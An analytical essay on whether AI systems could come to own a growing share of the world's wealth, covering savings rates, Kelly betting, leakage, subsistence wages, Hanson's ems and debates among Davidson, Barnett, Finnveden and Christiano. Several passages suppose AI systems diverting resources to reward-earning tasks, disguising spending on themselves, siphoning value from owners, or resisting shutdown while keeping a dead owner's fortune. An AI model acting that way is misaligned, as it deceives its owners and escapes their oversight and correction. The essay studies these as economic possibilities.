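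The constant entry of new investors can also stop any one type of investor from accumulating all the wealth. This happens in the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality (2020)*, where prices reflect the beliefs of rich people who were right in the past, while people with more accurate current beliefs have yet to grow rich. After full automation, however, young people would have no wages to invest, and the new investors might themselves be AI systems.

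### Patient humans count for more than average humans

In the long run, the fastest-growing part of human-held capital (H) makes up most of the total, so comparing AI owners only with the average person would be a mistake.

Suppose AI systems own 1 percent of all wealth, very patient human owners have 10 percent, and other people have the remaining 89 percent. If the wealth of the AI systems and the patient owners grows at the same rate, and everyone else's grows more slowly, the patient owners will always have ten times as much as the AI systems. Everyone else's share approaches zero, so the human share of wealth settles at 10/11, or about 91 percent. If the patient owners started with 1 percent, it would settle at 50 percent, and if they started with 0.1 percent, at about 9 percent.

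AI systems could thus save far more than most people without taking over most of the economy. To push the human share toward zero, their capital would also have to grow faster than that of the most patient human owners. Everyone else's share approaches zero in all three cases.

Trammell and Patel give reasons to expect such patient human owners. Family trusts can already leave wealth to descendants without letting them spend it quickly, and people would have more reason to use these trusts if heirs could never earn back what they spent. American foundations have to spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year, but this would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher. Trammell and Patel also point out that AI systems may be easier to bind to a policy than people are. A human owner could therefore bind an heir's AI manager, and an AI owner could bind itself.

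### Would AI owners earn better returns?

If AI systems and humans saved equally, AI-held capital would still grow faster if it earned a higher return. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents (2025)* models investors who repeatedly divide their wealth among bets on an uncertain outcome. If only one investor divides it according to the true probabilities, that investor's share of total wealth converges to 1 and everyone else's to 0, regardless of the size of the economy. An AI system that forecast better than any human could increase its share of wealth in this way for as long as it kept that advantage.

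People could buy the same forecasts, however. Trammell and Patel expect investing genius to stop mattering once AI systems do the investing, because everyone with the same budget would get equally good advice. They allow that some investors might profit for a while from private knowledge. The argument also depends on AI advisers passing on their best ideas, and an adviser that could own assets might prefer to trade on them itself.

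Richer investors tend to earn higher returns. Between 1980 and 2010, the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns, which Piketty attributes to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, and small investors can rarely buy into such firms while they are growing fastest. At first, these advantages would help rich humans and the institutions they own, not AI systems with 1 percent of the world's wealth divided among them. They could help AI systems that pooled their money or founded the fast-growing firms themselves.

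### Risk and the Kelly rule

An investor can also grow their wealth faster by taking more risk, up to a point. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, is to choose the investments that maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. The rule uses the logarithm because each gain or loss multiplies wealth, so an investor who loses half of a fortune has to double the remainder to recover.

Suppose an investor can stake any fraction of their wealth once a year on a bet that has a 60 percent chance of winning and pays even money. The Kelly stake is 20 percent.

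| Part of wealth staked each year | Growth in average wealth | Growth in typical wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin sooner or later |

The average and typical results differ because a few very lucky investors pull up the average. If investors stake 40 percent of their wealth each year, average wealth grows by 8 percent a year, but most investors slowly lose money. AI systems that followed the Kelly rule and started with 1 percent of all wealth would typically own half after about 230 years if people didn't bet, and after about 400 years if people staked 5 percent of their wealth each year.

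Trammell and Patel use a general form of this result. It assumes that everyone saves at the same rate and has the same investment opportunities, and that some people invest in roughly the Kelly way. The chance that this group owns at least 99 percent of the world's wealth, or any other share below 100 percent, then approaches certainty over time. *Dreamtime Finance* describes a simple version of the strategy that does not depend on today's prices. An investor who expects land to make up 30 percent of the world's wealth in the distant future would put 30 percent of a portfolio into land now.

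People may well be more cautious than the Kelly rule recommends. Someone who lives on savings has to keep spending them through a bad decade, while an AI system might be able to wait it out. The best stake for an investor who cares about relative wealth also depends on how much wealth that investor has. Lo and colleagues show that if a dominant investor is slightly more cautious than Kelly, a small rival should be slightly bolder than Kelly to maximize its expected share. AI systems with 1 percent of the wealth would be in the small rival's position. Trammell and Patel advise anyone who is far behind and wants a large share to take unusual risks, and to expect to go bust.

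Blume and Easley find that attitudes to risk do not affect who survives in complete markets, which seems to conflict with this. But they assume total resources stay within fixed bounds. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses (2011)* finds that in a growing economy, the less "effectively" risk-averse agent survives in the long run, other things being equal.

This depends as much on saving as on taking risks. In the standard model, a single number, γ, measures how much people dislike both risk and uneven consumption over time. If the return on capital is r and people discount the future at a rate ρ, their wealth grows at (r−ρ)/γ when there is no uncertainty and no wage income. With a return of 10 percent and a discount rate of 2 percent, an owner's wealth grows by 8 percent a year if their γ is 1 and by 4 percent if it is 2. The second owner spends more now because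 they expect to be richer later. If the first owner were an AI system that started with 1 percent of all capital and the second were humanity, which held the rest, the AI system would own half after 115 years, even though both were equally patient and took no risks.

The same paper finds that if ordinary risk aversion is above one, the agent with the strongest habits survives, where habits include wanting to keep up with other people's consumption. This might favor people, since AI systems may not care about keeping up with others.

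### How much would leakage matter?

So far, owners have received everything their capital earned. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that human owners would not keep receiving all of it, and that they would eventually lose their position even if only a small part went to AI systems. If 1 percent of the value goes to AI systems in one round of growth, AI systems make up 1 percent of capital holders in the next, and the human share keeps shrinking geometrically.

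Millidge expects AI-run businesses to keep some of the gains from investors' capital, because investors cannot know exactly what their money is worth to each borrower. To keep all the gains, investors would have to charge every AI-run business the most it was willing to pay. They might come close in an old and predictable industry, as landlords did with tenant farmers. In a new industry, the business knows much more than the investor does. It can save whatever it earns above the price of its capital.

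Millidge gives the example of the European aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but lost its dominance within one or two centuries. Many aristocratic families still grew richer in absolute terms.

A geometric decline can be fast or extremely slow. Consider a calculation that is separate from Millidge's. AI systems start with nothing, and a fraction ℓ of the new wealth produced by human-owned capital leaks to them. AI systems keep everything their own capital produces, and both groups reinvest all their income at the same return. When total wealth W grows by 1 percent, human wealth grows by only (1−ℓ) percent, so that

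human share = (W/W₀)^(−ℓ)

The share halves after 1/ℓ doublings of the economy. A thousandfold expansion is about ten doublings.

| Leakage from new wealth | Human share after tenfold growth | After thousandfold growth | After millionfold growth | Human wealth after thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 93% | 87% | 933 times |
| 10% | 79% | 50% | 25% | 501 times |
| 25% | 56% | 18% | 3% | 178 times |
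| 50% | 32% | 3% | 0.1% | 32 times |

At 1 percent leakage, people would lose half their share only after the economy had doubled 100 times, to about 10^30 times its original size, and it would reach physical limits long before then. Millidge is right that anything short of complete capture lowers the human share, but under these assumptions, 1 percent leakage would leave people with nearly all of their share for as long as growth could plausibly last, while 50 percent leakage would leave them with very little.

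Millidge's version is harsher because the whole human share falls by 1 percent each round, not just the human part of the new wealth. The share then halves after 69 rounds. If a round is one doubling of the economy, thousandfold growth leaves people with 90 percent at 1 percent leakage, 35 percent at 10 percent, and 0.1 percent at 50 percent. Millidge doesn't specify how long these "economic generations" last, but if each took one year, even a 1 percent leak would halve the human share within a lifetime.

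Rounds might be short if capital wore out quickly, because owners might lose some value to AI systems when they replaced equipment as well as when they expanded. Suppose wealth grows by 18 percent a year, equipment loses value at Albrecht's rate of 30 percent a year, and leakage applies to replacement too. A 10 percent leak then halves the human share in about 14 years, instead of 39 if only new wealth leaked. A 1 percent leak halves it in about 144 years instead of 385.

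How much of the gain AI systems would keep matters more than whether they would keep any, and nobody has measured it. Millidge guesses that incumbents in past economic revolutions kept less than half of the value, but the rest went to other people, such as industrialists, engineers and workers. That history shows how easily established owners can lose share to newcomers, but not how much AI systems would keep, which would depend on their pay, the law and who owned them.

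*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models an AI breakthrough that abruptly reduces ordinary households' share of consumption and raises that of people who own private AI capital. Households can protect themselves partly by buying public AI stocks. Their loss closely resembles a leak, but there is no dilution because the winners are human.

Christiano anticipated much of the leakage argument. If value is destroyed, everyone grows more slowly and the shares stay the same. If someone else captures it, the position that lets them do so is a valuable asset. A sensible investor with x percent of the world's resources would own x percent of such assets, and so would recover x percent of the losses.

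That reply works only if the AI systems that gain what investors lose have owners, because investors cannot buy part of a system that owns itself. Legal or effective ownership by AI systems would therefore make permanent a loss that owners could otherwise recover. Investors might still recover some of the value in other ways, such as lending to AI-owned businesses, but they would have no claim to the profits.

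The leak might also grow over time. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline (2026)* models an economy in which households own all the AI capacity, but AI agents divert some of it from useful work to tasks that merely earn them rewards. They divert more as AI becomes abundant. In one simulation, a loss cuts the next period's AI capacity by 20 percent, diversion falls, and the probability of another loss drops from 4.88 to 2.97 percent. As households rebuild the stock, diversion and risk rise again. Diversion lowers useful output but does not create AI-owned capital, so it is closer to Christiano's case of destroyed value. But if AI agents could keep what they diverted, a leak that started at 1 percent might grow.

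The main danger of small leaks of income from human-owned capital to AI systems may be that they provide starting capital. Suppose capital returns 18 percent a year, AI systems start with nothing and spend nothing, and 1 percent of the return on human-owned capital leaks to them. If people reinvest the rest, AI systems own half of all capital after 385 years. If people instead spend 2 percent of their wealth each year, it takes 118 years, and if they spend 10 percent, about 40. In the last two cases, once the leak has given AI systems their first holdings, their share grows mainly because they save more than people do.

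Value could also flow from AI systems to people. AI systems would have to buy land and materials from people, might pay taxes to human governments, and would sometimes make bad deals. If everyone reinvested everything, people lost 10 percent of their new wealth to AI systems, and AI systems lost 30 percent of theirs to people, the human share would settle at 75 percent.

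## Would AI systems earn more than they cost to run?

AI systems need some capital before it can compound. A system that starts with nothing has to earn more than it costs to run, receive a gift, or divert someone else's money. Several writers on the economics of AI expect competition to push pay down to an AI subsistence wage, which just covers the computing, energy and other costs of running a system, leaving nothing to save from earnings. If they are right, most AI systems would never acquire property even if the law allowed them to own it.

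### How copying pushes pay down to cost

This example uses invented prices. Running one copy of an AI bookkeeper for a year costs $4,000, made up of $2,800 in rent for a computer worth $7,000, $800 for electricity and $400 for space in a data center. Clients pay $40,000 a year for each of the first 10,000 copies, a little less than they would pay a person. Each of these copies could save $36,000 a year if it owned itself.

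Anyone who can start another copy of the software can spend $4,000 and collect $40,000, so the number of copies will grow. A human bookkeeper takes two decades to raise and train, but a new copy can start work as soon as a computer is available. As copies multiply, the most valuable work runs out and prices fall. Suppose that pay per copy halves each time the number of copies quadruples.

| Copies at work | Yearly pay per copy | Surplus per copy | Surplus of all copies |
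|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $40,000 | $36,000 | $360 million |
| 40,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 | $640 million |
| 250,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1 billion |
| 640,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $640 million |
| 1,000,000 | $4,000 | None | None |

The expansion stops at a million copies, because one more would earn only enough to cover its own cost. Clients now spend $4 billion a year on AI bookkeeping. Of this, the owners of the computers receive $2.8 billion, the power companies $800 million, and the owners of the data centers $400 million. If people own all of these assets, they receive all of the income.

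A shortage of computers would raise the bookkeepers' pay without helping them to save. If only 250,000 computers existed, clients would pay $8,000 for each copy, but the copies would bid against one another for computers until the rent rose from $2,800 to $6,800, and the computers' owners would receive the whole gain. In the long run, when land and energy are the scarce inputs, Epoch AI expects the energy needs of AI systems to set the floor for wages.

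Companies that sell AI may already be in a similar position. According to *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, prices will fall to the cost of computing if smaller models trained to imitate larger ones (distilled models) perform about as well as the originals. The laboratory with the lowest costs could then win the whole market and still make no profit. Laboratories can avoid this by improving their models faster than rivals can imitate them, but an AI system selling its own labor would have to stay ahead of both imitators and newer models.

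### Hanson's copied minds

The economist Robin Hanson made most of this argument in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), but about a different kind of machine. He imagined that engineers learn to model a person's brain cell by cell and run the model on a computer before anyone knows how to write intelligent software from scratch. The resulting "upload" would think and behave like the original person, and could work, own things and agree to be copied.

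Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about whether more lawyers like her should exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start without her possessions, spouse or job. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. She keeps agreeing to more copies until wages fall to the lowest income she thinks makes such a life worthwhile. Most uploads might refuse to think this way, but a few who accept it would be enough to lower wages for the whole profession. Many of the earlier lawyers would lose their jobs even though the number of lawyers had risen, and a large fraction of those still working would be copies of one person.

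If wages were well above the minimum, a lender could pay for a copy's new brain and body, and the copy could repay the loan from its wages and still find life worth living. Lack of money would therefore not hold back copying for long. Hanson expected the number of uploads to grow as fast as people could arrange loans, build the hardware and learn new jobs.

He also saw how copies might keep some of their pay. A family of copies could let one authority decide how many copies to make, so that its members don't undercut one another. In the bookkeeping example, a family that controlled the whole market would keep the most, $1 billion a year, by stopping at 250,000 copies. But the arrangement would fail if a second family of equally good bookkeepers entered the market.

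Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage of an "em", his later word for an upload, must fall to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training an em for the job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that kind of work. If training the bookkeeper cost $500 million and a million copies shared the cost over one year, pay would be $4,500 instead of $4,000, but the extra $500 would go to whoever paid for the training. The em could save only the extra pay that induces it to compete, and developers who can choose what an AI system wants might not need to offer that.

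Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* puts the argument into a formal growth model. Investors buy computers until a year's use of one earns just enough to cover the interest on its price plus the value it loses as newer computers get cheaper. Those yearly earnings equal (I + d)P, where P is the computer's price, I the interest rate and d the yearly rate at which computer prices fall. Once machines compete for human jobs, this is also the wage. In Hanson's example, computer prices halve every two years, so d is about 35 percent. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a $7,000 computer must earn about $2,800 a year, the rent in the bookkeeping example. Two years later, an equivalent computer costs half as much and must earn only about $1,400 a year, and human wages for the same work have also halved.

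In this model, it makes little difference whether machines are independent or owned by investors. Those who pay to create a machine must get their money back from what it earns, and Hanson notes that they can do so by either owning the machine or lending to it. An independent AI system that starts out in debt for its hardware would pay its lenders as much as an investor-owned system would pay its owner.

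In Hanson's example, the economy grows by 45 percent a year after the change, compared with 4.3 percent before, and consumption per machine falls rapidly. Income per human can rise very fast if people keep a constant fraction of capital, but the model doesn't establish that they would. A subsistence wage for machines would help people keep their capital, because machines that cannot save cannot buy it.

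The later accounts describe the same outcome. In the summary of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, ems work most of the time for near-subsistence wages while humans live comfortably on the margins of em society. An Econlib post by someone who had discussed the matter with Hanson reports near-complete agreement that intelligent machines would vastly outnumber people and earn only enough to subsist, while people would continue to consume far more than subsistence.

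### Davidson's use of the argument

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson argues that subsistence wages for AI systems would protect the human share of income. Davidson accepts that people will no longer earn wages but expects a small fraction of them to keep owning assets that produce a large income. If AI systems earn nothing, all income comes from capital and goes to humans. If they do earn wages, the supply of computing can grow fast enough to push those wages down to subsistence, leaving AI systems with far less than humans earn from capital. Davidson proposes taxing AI systems if they earn much more than subsistence.

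A commenter objected that, by the same logic, monkeys would have nothing to fear from humans taking over the economy, because humans would multiply until they lived at subsistence level. Davidson replied that subsistence wages matter because AI systems would spend everything they earned on renting the computers they run on, leaving no disposable income with which to steer production toward their own preferences. The economy might still build many chips, but only insofar as they helped supply people with what they wanted. Monkeys are in a different position because no part of the human economy exists to provide them with goods and services.

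That answer depends on people already having the money. In an economy of subsistence wages, a person without assets would be nearly as badly off as monkeys, which own nothing, regardless of how much AI systems could save.

The commenter then compared AI systems to companies. By Davidson's reasoning, no company could grow, because competition would make its expenses equal to its revenue. But some companies earn more than their running costs, invest the difference, and gain a lasting advantage from their size or from network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. Some AI systems could do the same.

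Davidson conceded that AI wages would probably not sit exactly at the limit, just as human wages throughout history have not, but said they might come close. Davidson then wrote that AI wages near the limit would be a strong reason "not to expect" humans to keep more money than AI systems, which is the reverse of the post's argument and looks like a slip. The commenter replied that this was what they had been trying to argue, and the discussion of wages ended there.

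The comparison with companies is imperfect. A company in a competitive industry grows mostly by reinvesting the ordinary return on its owners' capital or by raising new money from investors, and the growth belongs to those owners and investors. An AI system with no capital has no such return to reinvest. It would need an advantage that others could not copy, and software is much easier to copy than a company with its staff, customers and reputation.

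Luck would not leave AI systems with a surplus. Suppose half of all new AI bookkeepers bring in $6,000 and half bring in $2,000, each costs $4,000, and all start on borrowed money. Ignoring interest, lenders lose $2,000 on each failure, so to break even they must collect $6,000 from each success, which leaves the successful bookkeepers with nothing. They would keep something only if they could hide how well they were doing, and Millidge's argument for leakage depends on the same lack of information.

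### Early access and disguised spending

Davidson expects people to keep up during a boom by having AI systems invest for them. A commenter pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, however good their advice. The commenter accepted that the law would shut out most AI systems too, but thought the few inside a fast-growing company could copy themselves quickly and exploit their position.

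A third participant asked why those systems would gain influence faster than people who had the same access and equally capable AI help, and no one in the thread gave a good answer. Davidson appears to have replied that restricted access would concentrate economic power among the humans with legal permission to invest, at the expense of everyone else, including AI systems. That seems right unless the AI systems inside the company own themselves or keep part of what they manage, since the advantage of fast copying goes to whoever owns the copies.

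The commenter's remaining objection was that AI systems could disguise what they spend on themselves. They would have many ways to form complicated legal organizations and blur the lines between consumption, trade, employment and investment, which would also make them as hard to tax as corporations. For instance, an AI-run bookkeeping firm might buy twice the computing power its clients need, record the purchase as a business expense, and use the rest for its own project. Davidson called this a distinctive way for the economy to shift toward AI preferences, and noted that it could happen even if AI systems received no wages.

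Competition also limits such spending, as long as at least one rival avoids it. A firm whose computing costs were twice what they needed to be would lose its clients to an honest rival. But if every available AI system padded its costs in the same way, and nobody could tell, the padded cost would become the market price. Official figures would then show AI systems earning only enough to cover their running costs, even though part of those costs paid for things no human wanted.

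How much AI systems could divert depends on how well developers can control what the systems pursue. Trying to make the best case against the post's conclusion, Davidson describes a world in which people must deploy superintelligent AI systems to compete, and the systems give them a tiny bit of value while siphoning off more than 99 percent. Davidson finds the scenario coherent but unlikely on that scale. Whether diverted money becomes wealth depends on how it is used. Chips bought for a company that no human effectively owns add to AI-held capital, while computing time spent on a private project is gone at the end of the year.

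### Would AI systems be scarce enough to command more?

*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, by Matthew Barnett, argues that people should grant legal freedoms to sufficiently advanced AI systems. In a January 2025 comment, Lukas Finnveden asked how such systems would get enough money to use their freedom, and doubted that they could earn that much.

If developers can build AI systems that do what their users intend, most people will use those and not pay extra for independent ones. If developers can't, Finnveden still expects AI systems' wages to cover only their running costs, because people could create AI systems in huge numbers and with widely varying motivations, and some would surely work for that little. Finnveden thinks people will eventually earn next to nothing too, but "humans start out with all the wealth." Barnett's post borrows Millidge's example of the European aristocracy,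 who lost ground to people who earned wages. In Finnveden's view, AI systems could not gain ground on humans that way.

Barnett answered that there was nothing inherently wrong with AI systems earning subsistence wages. For comparison, most freed slaves received little money at emancipation and gained some autonomy through paid work. But Barnett also thought that AI systems might earn more than they cost to run, at least for a while. Capital is far more abundant than labor today, which keeps human wages well above subsistence, and the first AI workers would enter the same market. If GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, could own itself and sell its labor, it might earn $20 a month, which Barnett thought would pay for its hosting and perhaps leave some money for other goals.

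The GPT-4o example leaves out competition. OpenAI would have no reason to switch off its own copies, so the independent GPT-4o would be selling the same service as its developer, and any rival laboratory with a similar model could undercut both.

Barnett argued that whether AI systems' pay soon fell to their running costs would depend on whether AI labor is easier to expand than ordinary capital. Barnett found this plausible but did not find the arguments for it overwhelming. Epoch AI's comparison gives it some support in the short run. The world's computing power routinely doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be a huge job. Rapid innovation could keep pay above those costs for years, but the extra pay would also make it worthwhile to build more computers.

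Barnett's other condition is regulation that makes new AI systems costly to create, which could keep their wages above subsistence indefinitely. The gain from this scarcity would go to whoever holds the permit to run a copy, not automatically to the owner of the hardware, as in a chip shortage. In cities that limited the number of taxis, much of the benefit went to the owners of taxi licenses, and many drivers had to rent a license from them. An AI system would be in the same position as those drivers if its developer held the permit. It would gain only if it held the permit itself, or if the law set a minimum wage and ensured that the system received it.

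People would also be tempted to break such rules. In the blog post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson supposes that an em costs $10 a year to create but earns $100. Many people would then be tempted to run hidden copies and force them to work, and catching them might require continually inspecting every object that could house a computer. The same temptation would undermine a cap on the number of AI systems. Enforcement would be much harder if each system could run on a laptop than if it needed a large data center.

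Even AI systems that earned a surplus might not keep it. Another commenter under Barnett's post remarked that if Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had legal status, the company could ask it nicely and it would sign all its rights back. Developers train their models partly on human approval, which tends to make them compliant. A compliant model's pay would go back to its developer, and the human share would be unaffected.

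### Endowments and promised payments

An AI system with an endowment could save even if its labor earned no more than its costs. Suppose someone gives the AI bookkeeper $1 million, which earns 5 percent, or $50,000, a year. The system spends $4,000 of that to keep running and adds the other $46,000 to its capital without doing any work. If it instead ran as twelve copies, none of them doing paid work, only $2,000 would be left to save.

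Barnett describes two ways people might create independent AI systems. Some might do so for the same reason they have children, because they value a being with goals of its own. Others might do so unintentionally. After a billionaire died, for example, an AI system that had served them might keep pursuing what they would have wanted and resist anyone who tried to shut it down or take control of it. If it also kept control of the billionaire's fortune, it would start with far more capital than any AI worker could earn. Finnveden thought some people would give wealth to AI systems but doubted this would amount to a large fraction of the world's wealth.

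A government could also pay certain AI systems a basic income. Finnveden pointed out that the government would have to control their creation, because otherwise anyone could bankrupt it by creating more recipients. The government would then, in effect, choose which AI systems to create and fund.

Developers might also promise to pay AI systems for cooperating, for example for admitting that their goals differ from the ones their developers intended. Such a promise is a conditional endowment, and it has the same problem with copies. If each copy could claim the reward, the developer could owe an unlimited amount, so it would have to promise one sum to the model as a whole. A system that is not a legal person also could not sue a developer who broke the promise. A human trustee could hold the money for the system, but the trustee would need legal duties that a court would enforce.

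Whether AI systems are promised a fixed sum or a percentage of wealth matters more than how generous the promise is meant to be. In a world with $500 trillion of wealth, a payment of $1 billion would give AI systems 0.0002 percent of the total. A promise of 1 percent of all future wealth would give them a large enough starting share that, if their wealth then grew 5 percentage points a year faster than human wealth, they would own half of everything after 92 years.

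### How large a margin would matter

AI systems could save out of their pay only if something kept competing copies out and the systems themselves, rather than their owners, lenders or landlords, collected the resulting surplus. A system that owned itself and had the exclusive right to make its own copies would meet both conditions, provided no other model could do the same work. A system that had a legal right to own property but no control over copying would earn only enough to cover its running costs.

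"Near subsistence" is vague, however. A reviewer of Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) on the Bayesian Investor blog asks whether it means wages 1 percent above subsistence or 50 percent. To see why this matters, suppose that AI systems receive 60 percent of the economy's income as pay, cover their running costs from it, and save the rest. People receive all other income, including what AI systems spend on chips, energy and land, and they save a quarter of it.

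| AI pay above running cost | AI surplus as a part of total income | AI systems' part of all new savings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 2% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 19% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% |

At a margin of 1 percent, AI systems would accumulate wealth slowly. A margin of 10 percent might still count as near subsistence, but AI systems would acquire almost a fifth of new wealth from the start, even before earning income on accumulated capital. Davidson's argument therefore holds only if AI pay is very close to running costs, not just low by human standards.

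## Does human ownership of AI firms keep the income in human hands?

If a company owns an AI system, anything the system earns above its running costs is the company's profit and belongs to the shareholders, so the system has nothing to save. Suppose an AI-run law firm takes in $100 million a year and spends $60 million on computing and $10 million on electricity and rent. The remaining $30 million goes to its shareholders. The $60 million goes to a cloud company, which passes it on to its own suppliers, lenders and shareholders, and the $10 million goes to the owners of power stations and buildings. If people own all of these businesses, every dollar eventually reaches a person or a government, and the human share of income stays at 100 percent even though no human did any of the work.

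Davidson uses this reasoning in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* to answer the claim that people will lose their economic position once they stop earning wages. Losing wages cannot lower the human share unless property, or the benefit of it, also passes to AI systems. Davidson sees two ways this could happen. AI systems could earn wages and keep them, or imperfectly aligned systems could make more and more decisions for people without serving their interests.

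Competition does not obviously favor AI ownership. An owner who wants to keep up with rivals can tell AI systems to make as much money as possible, never check on them, and still own the result. Checking is slow, so competition may well push owners to stop doing it, but they don't have to give the firm away to save that time. A rival firm that owned itself would run on the same software and could not reinvest a larger share of its profits. Human managers, however, often work harder when they own stock. If AI systems did too, owners who gave them a stake would outcompete owners who didn't, and competition would favor AI ownership. But developers who can choose a system's goals would not need such incentives.

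### Matching the best AI investor

Davidson also expects people to have AI systems invest for them, as venture capital funds already invest other people's money. Christiano (2019) had described a more general version of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much "flexible influence", meaning resources they can later use for whatever they turn out to want. The name comes from game theory, where mathematicians can prove that the second player in some two-player games has no guaranteed way to win, because the first player could use any such strategy themselves.

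In an economy, a group's size is measured by its wealth, so people who start with 99 percent of all wealth and copy the best available strategy should keep about 99 percent. The assumption does not apply to people who own nothing, since they have no capital to invest in that strategy.

It also requires people to have access to the same investments and to AI systems that are loyal to them, as capable as any disloyal system, and no more expensive to run. The systems must be able to identify which resources will matter in the future, even when their owners can't, and the owners must let them act on that judgment. In a long debate with Christiano about the post, Wei Dai said the "assumption" was really a goal that researchers would have to achieve. Christiano agreed that the goal deserved a better name.

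Dai's main objection was that an AI system that respects its user's wishes will also go along with the user's mistakes. Developers want AI systems to be corrigible, which means roughly that they accept correction and respect what their users want. If the owner of a coal company refuses to sell, a corrigible adviser will leave the money in coal, while an AI system investing for itself will move its own money elsewhere. Christiano replied that owners could give much broader instructions. For example, they could tell the system to make money and keep them in control of the company and its profits, rather than to start a car company.

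Dai thought Christiano took what a user wants to mean narrow requests when arguing that the system would be safe, but broad ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow requests described a stage of training, and that the finished system would act on what its user would want after reflection. They did not resolve the matter in that exchange. The dispute matters for ownership because the most profitable plan may be one that no owner could understand, so making money can conflict with keeping the owner in control.

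Owners also have to want to keep their wealth in human hands. Christiano worried about people who hand their resources to an unaligned AI system because it seems like a good idea at the time. Leaving a fortune to an AI companion adds directly to the AI share, whereas money spent on yachts goes to other people. Not every owner has to keep their wealth from AIs, because the fastest-growing human fortunes will eventually make up most of human wealth.

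### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Millidge doubts that even determined owners could keep up, because a technological revolution changes what counts as capital. Before the Industrial Revolution, most capital was farmland, which earned predictable rent. Factories, canals and railways were riskier, but the successful ones earned much more and could expand in ways an estate could not. Industrialists often began with a small loan for one mill or mine and paid for the next out of profits. Landowners' experience of letting farms did not help them value a steam engine.

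Piketty's historical estimates show how far an owner's share of national wealth could fall from holding the wrong asset. In the eighteenth century, farmland in Britain and France was worth four to five years of national income, well over half of all wealth. Today it is worth less than a tenth of one year's national income and less than 2 percent of all wealth. A family that owned 1 percent of the farmland throughout, and bought nothing else with its rents, would have gone from owning more than 0.5 percent of the nation's wealth to owning less than 0.02 percent.

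Critics of the comparison point out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average and that many could live without working, but this depends on which heirs they count. England and Scotland had 322 peers in 1707, and their successors are easy to find because they still have titles. The old landowning class was much larger, since nobles alone made up about 2 percent of Europe's population in the eighteenth century, or several million people. Few of their descendants can be living on farm rents, given how little farmland is now worth. A count of today's titled families also leaves out those that died out or were ruined.

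Wills provide better evidence. The economic historians Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins used them to follow families with rare surnames in England and Wales from 1858 to 2012. They found that each generation kept about 70 to 75% of the previous generation's underlying wealth advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, a family with ten times the typical fortune would be expected to have 1.5 to 1.7 times the typical fortune five generations later. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right, since the heirs are still richer than average but have lost most of the family's lead.

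Landowners could in principle have sold their land and bought factories and railways. Some did, but the law restricted others. Trammell and Patel mention fee tails, which kept an estate in the family and which most Western countries abolished one to two centuries ago. Fee tails protected fortunes from wasteful heirs, but they also made it hard for sensible heirs to exchange land for railway shares. A family trust written today to last through an AI boom could create the same problem if it specified which assets to hold.

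The comparison's main weakness is that landowners could not own the industrialists who overtook them, who were people with scarce skills and their own ambitions. An owner of loyal AI systems could have as many industrialists as the computers could run, all working to enrich the owner. If landowners had been able to do the same, one with a tenth of the country's capital would also have had about a tenth of its industrialists and engineers. The history is therefore a good warning about AI systems that own themselves or pursue their own aims, but it is much less relevant to systems that belong to someone and do what the owner wants.

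### Can an investor buy a piece of everything?

An investor who can't tell which new industries will succeed could try indexing, which means buying a small share of all of them. Millidge argues that indexing fails when it is most needed. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 holds large, established American companies, while much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new ones. No fund holds every startup in Silicon Valley. A saver whose pension fund invests in a venture capital fund may own a little of some of them, after paying fees to the intermediaries. Some firms also grow so fast on so little money that they hardly need to sell shares to outsiders.

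Suppose that each year new firms make up 2 percent of the market's value, and that index investors get none of it. After 30 years, someone who held an index fund would have about 55 percent of their original share of the market (0.98^30 ≈ 0.55). The rest would have gone to the founders and early backers of the new firms. If these were people, the human share would not have changed, because index investors would have lost only to other humans. The human share would fall only if the new firms belonged to AI systems.

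The leading AI developers also need outside money to grow. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion of spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from its recent share sales. A frontier developer that owned itself would face similar bills and would have to borrow or sell shares to humans to pay them. A self-owned business that only rented existing AI models might not need investors.

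Trammell and Patel raise a different version of the objection, that not everyone can buy shares in private firms. They report that these firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, a figure based on data on closely held shares and the assets of nonfinancial companies. If the figure compares the market value of shares with the value of assets, rising share prices could account for part of the increase. Even at 19 percent, most corporate capital is in companies whose shares anyone can buy.

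They attribute the rise to the growing importance of intangible assets, such as unpatented technology. Outsiders find such assets hard to value, and a firm that explained them in public would help its rivals. Large investors can pay for a private inspection, so they offer more for the shares than small investors would. Trammell and Patel expect this to continue, and add that if a few people owned nearly everything, few firms would pay to list their shares just to reach everyone else's savings. But AI could also make it easier to value intangible assets or to pool small savings, and they leave open which effect will be stronger.

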